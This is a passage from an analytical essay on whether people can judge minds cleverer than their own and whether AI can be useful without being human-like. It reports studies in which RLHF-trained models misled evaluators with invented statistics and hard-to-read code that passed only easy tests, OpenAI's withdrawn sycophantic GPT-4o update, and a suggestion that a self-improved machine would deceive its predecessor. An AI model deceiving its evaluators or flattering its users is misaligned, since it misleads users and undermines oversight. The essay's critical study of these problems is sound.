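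Davidson's argument also gives less support to the human model than it seems to. He requires a mind to be largely rational by human standards, which people themselves often fail to meet, as the students did with the Linda problem. A machine that never broke the conjunction rule would think less like those students, but they would still find it easy to interpret.

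## Can people recognise cognition better than their own?

Davidson was concerned with minds too strange for us to interpret. A mind could also be easy to interpret but too clever for us to assess, and then no human could say with authority that it was better than ours.

In 2011 the economist Robin Hanson started an online argument about whether a machine could improve its own intelligence, use the gain to improve itself again, and soon surpass everyone. He thought a general theory of intelligence would be pretty much a general theory of "betterness". He thought such theories might exist but were unlikely to give anyone great power.

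One commenter called the comparison empty, arguing that a general theory of betterness would absurdly need a single mechanism behind a better cup of tea, a better car and a better girlfriend, whereas many kinds of intelligent behaviour could easily depend on mechanisms that engineers might improve. The commenter is right that mental tasks have more in common than tea and cars do. A good memory helps with law, languages and chess, but nothing comparable improves both tea and cars. Hanson could reply, though, that ridiculing "betterness" doesn't settle *how much* mental tasks have in common.

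Another commenter raised a problem that would remain even if someone found the theory. Before changing its own code, a machine would have to judge whether the new version was more intelligent. The commenter thought it could only evaluate an intelligence equal to its own, and so couldn't tell whether a cleverer mind was saner or madder. The commenter said people have the same trouble with advisers, so they choose those who tell them what they want to hear, and blamed this for the Bush administration's belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

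If no mind can evaluate one above its own level, people can't be suitable judges of anything much cleverer than they are. Another participant in the same argument suggested a way round this. Programmers could add some artificial neurons to a program and see whether it got through mazes better, without needing a theory of intelligence or being good at mazes themselves.

### How a weaker judge can tell

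A beginner who would lose to two different chess programs can still find out which is stronger by letting them play each other. She only has to know the rules well enough to recognise checkmate. Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, and if one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 75 points is worth about 0.61. After a single game the beginner would often pick the wrong program. If there were no draws, though, the stronger one would win most of a 100-game match about 98 percent of the time.

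The same method works for advisers if someone records and scores their predictions, and if the results arrive before anyone has to choose between them. The invasion of Iraq showed which advisers had been wrong about the weapons, but too late to help with that choice. The commenter who worried about self-improving machines also pointed out that the improved version would have a motive to deceive the old one, because it would gain the old one's resources. A good record is weaker evidence if the adviser knew which predictions would be scored.

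Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions to reach 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. A clever friend might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). You could follow this method and see that it was better than yours, even if you would never have thought of it.

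It is harder to check that something *doesn't* exist. If your friend says that 8053 is prime, she has no pair of factors to show you, and to check this by trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions. Likewise, a doctor can point to a fracture on an X-ray, but it is much harder to show a patient that nothing is wrong with her.

### Proofs that nobody has read

A long mathematical proof can be very hard to check. OpenAI attempted ten research problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

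One solution is Lean, a language for writing a theorem and its proof as code so that a computer can check every step. The model that found the arguments in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that August, also translated all ten into Lean. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, largely the work of an unreleased model. Only about 42 percent of the main results in that release had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

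OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. We can't calculate an error rate from these figures, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts so quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expected some errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean version.

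Sutherland wanted OpenAI to also publish the problems its model had failed to solve. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant. The failures don't affect whether any particular proof is valid, but they matter a great deal when judging the model, because a model that solves 370 problems out of 400 is much more reliable than one that solves 370 out of 4,000.

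Many mathematicians disliked how the proofs were written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. They may well be right about the writing, and a proof that experts can't follow is less useful to them. But an editor who judged the proofs by their writing would have rejected correct ones as well as bad ones.

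Lean doesn't remove the need for human judgment, because someone has to check that the code states the right theorem. If I claim to have proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but my code covers only even numbers below 1,000, the computer will find no mistake.

Something less drastic seems to have happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. OpenAI announced the solution in September. Its model found it in about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

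A later dispute concerned the value of a theorem. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, "exists" mathematically, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. Once the Lean code was public, a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objected that the official problem description excludes this weak kind of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties. According to a second post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists who assessed the material mainly checked that the code matched the plain-language claims. The blogger is a fierce critic of OpenAI, but rerunning the code can't settle the objection, because it concerns which theorem deserves the credit.

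People may even have good reason to accept a proof before anyone understands it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The report is recent, and the result awaits formal recognition. The original proof reportedly had 17 million lines of code, which colleagues cut to 76,000, and two outside mathematicians ran checks and found no errors. A 265-page account of the ideas for human readers is still incomplete. If the report is accurate, mathematicians can recognise that the reasoning works but can't yet say what is good about it.

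### Learning to appreciate a better player

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

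AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing sequences of moves that might follow. The researchers took sequences it preferred and sequences it rejected, and recorded the activity in its neural network at each position. They looked for a small set of weights that made the weighted total of the activity at least as high at every step of the preferred sequence as at the same step of the rejected one. For some plans they reversed the comparison, because the point of the plan was to avoid something. They called each set of weights a concept.

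The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted human games. The first filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, without any explanation of the concepts, and tried four new puzzles for each concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

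| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but the reported gain of 6 percentage points fits a score out of 16.) In total, the grandmasters went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

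In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helps White, though it looks like a waste of time, because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever".

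It seems that people can learn to appreciate cognition better than their own, at least when they are already close to it. But the evidence is thin. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and admit that the first round of puzzles may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A second group practising on unrelated puzzles would have helped rule this out. The researchers also report a standard error of 0.12 for the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. That looks too small, because if scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, always by whole puzzles, the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.3.

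The filters also limit the conclusion, because some of the rejected concepts may have been good ideas that were too hard to teach, though many were probably familiar or applied to only one position. Even when a concept passed the filters, grandmasters didn't always accept it. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a grandmaster who rejected one of AlphaZero's pawn moves because it seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. Others mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else.

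### Training machines to win approval

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no checkmate and no Lean proof, so the companies that make chatbots often rely on users' preferences. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same question and say which they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns to give each answer *x* a score *r*(*x*) so that the differences between scores match people's choices:

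P(*x* preferred to *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))).

If two answers have the same score, people should choose each half the time. If one is ahead by 1, they should choose it 73 percent of the time, and if it is ahead by 2, 88 percent. The company then adjusts the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers.

Apart from the units, this is the Elo formula used to rate chess players, with people's preferences between answers in place of game results. If 60 percent of people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer will score about 0.4 higher, and training will make the chatbot more likely to produce similar answers. The formula also assumes that a single scale can represent people's preferences. If two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, no set of scores will fit these preferences.

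*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by comparing models before and after such training. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

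The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One imitated people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other came from the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human ratings for the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because the students usually wrote only two or three easy tests themselves. The results were similar in all three cases:

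| Task | Training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after the training, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. In the first case, the readers' verdicts were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

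The trained models were more persuasive in several ways. One invented impressive statistics about academic publishing, which a reader cited as a reason to agree. Another wrote a program so hard to follow that the student had to judge it by a few tests, all of which it passed. On the full set of tests, it passed only 27 percent, compared with 58 percent for the untrained model's program. The untrained model's program was also easier to read, and its errors were easier to spot.

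The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. Training in general doesn't explain them either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The models were small and are now old, so we can't infer much about today's chatbots from the exact percentages.

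### Flattery

Something similar happened on a much larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. According to OpenAI, the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update.

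Other studies have found similar reactions. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments with about 1,600 participants, people who received flattering advice about personal conflicts became more certain that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers more highly and trusted them more. In experiments on political topics, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that people considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and those that disagreed biased.

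These results are harder to interpret than the ones about reading and programming, because you can't look up whether you should apologise to your sister the way you can check a passage to see what its author wrote. The flattering answers seem bad mainly because people with no stake in the quarrel would judge it differently. Those people are human judges too, so flattery experiments compare one group of human judges with another. We trust the outsiders more because they have less reason to want a particular answer.

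### Telling a teacher from a flatterer

For anyone who wants correct answers, these experiments are strong evidence against the simplest appreciation account, on which an answer is better if its readers approve of it. The version that avoids circularity by taking people as they are has the same problem. It implies that the trained models had become better at answering questions, since hurried readers approved of their answers more often.

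An account that relies on more careful judges is still tenable. In the reading task, the official answers came from three to five people with unlimited time. In the earlier schema's terms, the purpose was the same and the judges were fairly similar, but the conditions were better. Hume's requirement that judges be free from prejudice excludes someone asking a chatbot about her own quarrel. Wiggins's version is tenable too, because its standard is whether an answer *merits* approval. And if the purpose is only to cheer someone up for an evening, a flattering answer may be the better one.

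But careful judges can still be misled, so the conditions have to exclude manipulation, which is hard to do without also excluding teaching. The grandmasters changed their minds about a bishop move after studying AlphaZero's calculations, and readers did the same about a passage after studying a model's arguments. In both cases, the machine's output brought human judgment closer to the machine's own.

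We can't tell from the grandmasters' scores whether they learned to play better or only to agree with AlphaZero, because an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. A weak but persuasive program could have taught them bad habits and produced the same scores. We call it teaching because AlphaZero wins games, whatever the grandmasters think of its moves. Lean similarly checks a proof whether or not mathematicians find it convincing, but they still need to read the theorem to know what was proved.

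This suggests that suitable judges must be able to test what they have learned against something that the system they are judging doesn't control. This condition isn't circular, because it doesn't use the word "better", and it is also a reply to the commenter who thought that no mind could evaluate one above its own. It is hardest to meet in cases like the quarrel with your sister. You could wait and see whether you regret not apologising, but if you have discussed her with the same chatbot every evening since, your regret is no longer an independent test.

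## Can a system without human-like intelligence be useful?

An airport can test whether a sniffer dog is useful by hiding explosives in some suitcases and counting how many the dog finds. The staff don't need to know how clever the dog is or how it tells explosives from shampoo. The airport chooses the goal, but the dog does the work with a sense of smell that no person has. The dog doesn't have to share the goal, and may only want the toy its handler gives it afterwards.

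Whether a system is useful depends on the person and their purpose. It is useful to someone if they achieve their purpose better with it than without it, after accounting for the money, time and effort it takes. A sniffer dog is useful to an airport but not to a child who wants help with fractions. The purpose doesn't have to be a good one, since a crowbar can be useful to a burglar.

On this definition, a system can plainly be useful without thinking like a person. Dogs and pocket calculators are examples, and few people who considered them would disagree. The idea that a system must think like a person to be useful is more tempting when a job seems to need planning or expert knowledge.

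### A railway network without a planner

Railway planners have to keep the track short, the journeys direct and the network working when a line fails. In *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, Tero and colleagues (2010) gave a version of this problem to the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*. The mould is a single large cell with no brain. It spreads out in search of food and connects what it finds with tubes.

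The researchers put food in 36 places representing cities around Tokyo, in an arena about 17 centimetres wide, and placed the slime mould at Tokyo. It first covered most of the land, then thinned out, and after 26 hours a network of tubes connected the food. In some runs they shone light on the areas that stood for mountains and lakes, because slime mould avoids bright light.

They compared the results with the real railways and with the shortest possible network connecting all the cities:

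| | Railways | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Total length (shortest network = 1) | about 1.8 | 1.75 |
| Average distance between cities (shortest network = 1) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance that one broken link cuts off part of the network | 4% | 20% (14% with light) |

In the shortest network, any broken link cuts something off. The railways and the slime mould's network both had extra links that usually prevented this, but the railways were safer. Tero and colleagues combined safety and length in one measure by dividing the chance that a break would cut nothing off by the network's total length. This gives 0.96/1.8, or about 0.53, for the railways, and 0.80/1.75, or about 0.46, for the slime mould without light. They reasonably call these results similar, but a break was five times as likely to cut off part of the slime mould's network, which might matter more to a passenger.

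The slime mould can do this without a plan because each tube grows when a lot of fluid flows through it and shrinks when little does. The researchers' model of this is

d*D*/d*t* = |*Q*|^γ / (1 + |*Q*|^γ) − *D*,

where *D* is how easily fluid passes through a tube, *Q* is the flow, and γ is how sharply the tube responds. With a steady flow, *D* settles at the value of the fraction. If γ is 1.8, a flow of 2 gives 0.78 and a flow of 0.2 gives 0.05, so ten times the flow makes a tube about 15 times as easy to flow through. The wide tube then draws fluid away from its neighbours, which shrink further. With suitable settings, a computer simulation of this rule scored 0.7 on the combined measure, beating both the railways and the slime mould.

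The slime mould had an easier job than a real planner because the three measures leave out land prices and passenger numbers. Tero and colleagues also point out that most transport networks grew without a clear overall design, so matching one isn't the same as matching a planner's best work. A railway company with a computer would have little use for the slime mould itself, but the rule may be more useful. The researchers suggest applying it to networks of remote sensors that have no central controller.

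### Predicting the shapes of proteins

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is a better example of a useful system because many scientists rely on it. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids whose function depends largely on how they fold. Finding a shape by experiment can take years, because scientists must produce and purify the protein, often crystallise it, and examine it with X-rays or other methods. In 2021, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, only 35 percent of human proteins had any entry in the main database of experimental structures, and many entries covered only part of the protein.

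One way to predict a protein's shape is to simulate the physical forces on the chain, but *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* explains that this takes too much computation even for proteins of moderate size. Another way is to look for clues in evolution. *Starting at Go* describes how amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together, even if they are far apart in the chain. For example, if one becomes larger, a smaller one beside it may keep the fit. AlphaFold looks for these patterns in related proteins from many organisms. It learned to predict shapes from them by training on about 170,000 structures that scientists had already worked out. A biochemist could use the same clue for two amino acids in ten species, but not for hundreds of amino acids in thousands of species at once.

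Every two years, research groups test their methods in a competition called CASP. The organisers give them the sequences of proteins whose structures other scientists have just solved, or are about to solve, but haven't released. The groups have three weeks to send in predictions, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains. The main score is

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈)/4,

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their experimental position, *P*₂ the percentage within two, and so on. If these are 70, 88, 96 and 98 percent, the score is 88.

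AlphaFold2 won in 2020 by a wide margin. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped assess the entries, found that its models were often almost indistinguishable from experimental structures (*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, 2021). *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that it scored 244.0 in the rankings, against 92.1 for the next team. These scores add up how far each team was above the average, so they don't mean that AlphaFold2 was 2.6 times as accurate. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* puts AlphaFold2's accuracy at almost 90 percent, compared with at most 60 percent for earlier systems.

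Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predicted protein shapes, including collections for research on pandemics, antibiotic resistance and neglected tropical diseases. A scientist who needs to be sure of a shape still has to check it by experiment. The shape of a single protein may also reveal little about what it does, because many proteins work in groups. AlphaFold2 couldn't predict the shapes of such groups on a large scale, but The Scientist reports that a team including Google DeepMind has since added almost two million of them to the database.

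Other groups are still improving protein structure prediction. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a Chinese team came first in several categories of the latest CASP competition with a system that runs several prediction programs and chooses among their results. The competition scores the predicted structures, so a program can win without thinking like a biochemist.

### Why build another human mind?

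In the online post that called artificial general intelligence useless, the writer drew a stronger conclusion from examples of good tools. The writer noted that the world already had about 7.7 billion general intelligences, and that you could hire most of them for less than two dollars an hour. The writer argued that nobody complained of a shortage of people and that 70 billion wouldn't be much better than 7 billion, so there was no reason to expect much from artificial ones. The writer compared building a human-like program to inventing a hammer that is also a teaspoon, which wouldn't transform the construction industry.

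One commenter replied that artificial minds could be faster, cheaper, better organised or more able than people, so even a machine no cleverer than the commenter could be extremely powerful. Another pointed out that employers have to recruit and train each new person, but can copy a program that already works. If a program costs $100 million to develop and runs as a million copies, its development costs $100 per copy.

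The author agreed in theory but thought copying was harder in practice. Companies in every field were employing people to adapt existing software, and often doing it badly. This is a fair point about costs, but artificial minds can still be useful, since a business may save money even after paying those people.

The claim that nobody complains of a shortage of people is also misleading. Patients often complain of a shortage of doctors, because a doctor takes years to train and can see only a few people an hour. A program that thought exactly like a good doctor could be very useful if it were available at night in a village without a doctor. The post's argument holds only for a machine that is no better than a person in any way that matters to the user, including price.

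The hammer comparison conflates being human-like with being general. The idea of strange intelligence allows for a system that is general without resembling a person. A builder wants a good hammer, but a hiker who doesn't know what will go wrong may prefer a penknife with ten mediocre tools. Google seems to favor generality. According to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, the company has broken up the AlphaFold team and moved some of its members to Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. This doesn't show that Gemini can do AlphaFold's job, and the protein database is still running.

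Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that researchers often assume generality is desirable without defining it. Generality could mean handling many tasks, many kinds of data or unfamiliar tasks. They also think developers use a tool's flexibility as an excuse to postpone deciding what it is for. If usefulness depends on a purpose, they are right that "generally useful" is an incomplete description. The hiker's penknife is useful because we can say what sort of things go wrong on a hike.

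### Complementing people instead of copying them

In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) also argue that we don't need to copy human intelligence when humans are not in short supply. They add the moral objection that a machine with a human-like psychology could presumably suffer and fear death, so building one to work for us would be building a slave. This is a reason not to copy human psychology, but it doesn't apply to a machine that could do human work without being able to suffer.

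One proposal is that AI should complement people. People almost always think with help from a notebook, a laptop or a colleague, so the aim should be to make the combination as capable as possible. Machines should take over necessary tasks that people do badly. An autopilot is useful because it isn't subject to lapses of attention, and a program that corrected people's biases would be useful only if it didn't share them. The Skeptic article that compared computers to submarines similarly proposes that machines look for cancer in CT scans and people discuss the treatment with patients.

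In his 2022 essay on the "Turing Trap", the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued for AI that complements people. He wrote that when machines imitate people closely enough to replace them, workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. When machines help people do new things, he argued, workers can still insist on a share of the gains. He thought both kinds of AI could be very valuable, but that companies, engineers and governments had too much incentive to pursue replacement.

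Suppose a translator earns $200 a day, and a machine can do the same work for $50. Her employer has little reason to pay her more than $50. If the machine instead needs her help but doubles the number of pages she can translate, she becomes worth more to her employer and may be able to ask for a rise.

This argument is about which jobs machines do, not how they think. Power looms replaced many weavers without resembling them. Machines that complement workers don't always protect their jobs either. If software doubles each translator's output but demand for translations doesn't grow, half of the translators may lose their jobs.

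### Do people and machines do better together?

If people and machines have different strengths, we might expect a combination to beat either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing.

They measured each difference by Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. Combinations did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average of −0.23. If the results follow bell curves of equal width, a combination would beat the better one alone about 44 percent of the time.

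Combinations lost most clearly on decisions, where people had to choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They gained on average (0.19) on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but there were only 34 such comparisons and the gain could be due to chance. Combinations gained when people alone were better than the AI alone (0.46) and lost when the AI alone was better (−0.54).

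Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this can happen. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of the two would be right if their mistakes were independent:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

In both tasks, someone who always knew whether to trust the people or the AI could have beaten both. If the people and the AI had made exactly the same mistakes, choosing between their answers couldn't have helped. Differences in their mistakes make a gain possible, but someone still has to recognise which answer is right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

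These experiments are a poor test of the proposal to divide work according to strengths. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

Most of the experiments also predate today's chatbots. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* of 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, covering only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The pattern was much the same, with combinations of people and AI doing better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two (−0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons could test the second result, because few experiments had also measured the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI divided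 the work, which supports the proposal, but the experiments also differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

People may also need more practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people got feedback, meaning they learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the average was positive (0.3), though the uncertainty range included a small loss. None of the studies varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same,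 so something else may explain the difference. But it makes sense that explanations would help more if feedback taught people when to believe them.

Working with an AI can help a person even when the AI would do better alone. A program helps a doctor if she diagnoses more patients correctly with it than without it, even if it would have done better without her. The hospital might then ask whether she should be making those diagnoses, but it may still want her to take responsibility for them.

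### Where resemblance helps

A machine's mistakes are easier to deal with when people can predict them. Suppose two programs each misread 50 out of 1,000 scans. The first program's mistakes are all among the 100 most blurred scans, as a person's might be. The second's are scattered at random. If a doctor rechecks those 100 scans and reads them all correctly, she will catch all 50 of the first program's mistakes but only about five of the second's. The first program is much more useful to her, though both are equally accurate.

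A system can be predictable without thinking like a person. A program that doesn't read scans the way a person does would be just as useful as one that does if it could reliably mark the scans it was unsure about. AlphaFold gives a confidence score with each prediction, so a biologist can tell which parts of a predicted protein structure to treat with caution without knowing what mistakes a person would make.

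Resemblance to human intelligence matters more in conversation. If someone asks for a quiet restaurant where she can tell her parents about her divorce, a helpful answer has to take account of things she hasn't mentioned, such as how far apart the tables are. A system that shared none of her associations would need a long list of instructions. Explanations also have to use ideas the listener has. AlphaZero's calculations could help grandmasters because the calculations consisted of chess moves, but the activity in its neural network would have meant nothing to them.

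Dietrich and colleagues think machines should resemble people above all in being good team members. A scientist can give AlphaFold a protein sequence and leave, because she can state exactly what she wants in advance. An architect designing a house with a family can't specify the result in advance, since the family may discover what they want only after seeing a few sketches. A machine helping with the design would have to follow their changing aims, explain its suggestions and know when to ask for help. Dietrich and colleagues argue that this requires a theory of mind, an understanding of what others know and want.

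But it is possible to understand a mind without having a similar one. A vet can learn what frightens cats without sharing their fears. Likewise, a machine could predict that people will get the Linda problem wrong and still answer it correctly itself, which would make it a better adviser than one that made the same mistake.

For some purposes the mistake is useful. A psychologist might want to try out an experiment on a simulated student before paying real students to take part. If she were studying why people break the conjunction rule, a program that always followed it would not help her.
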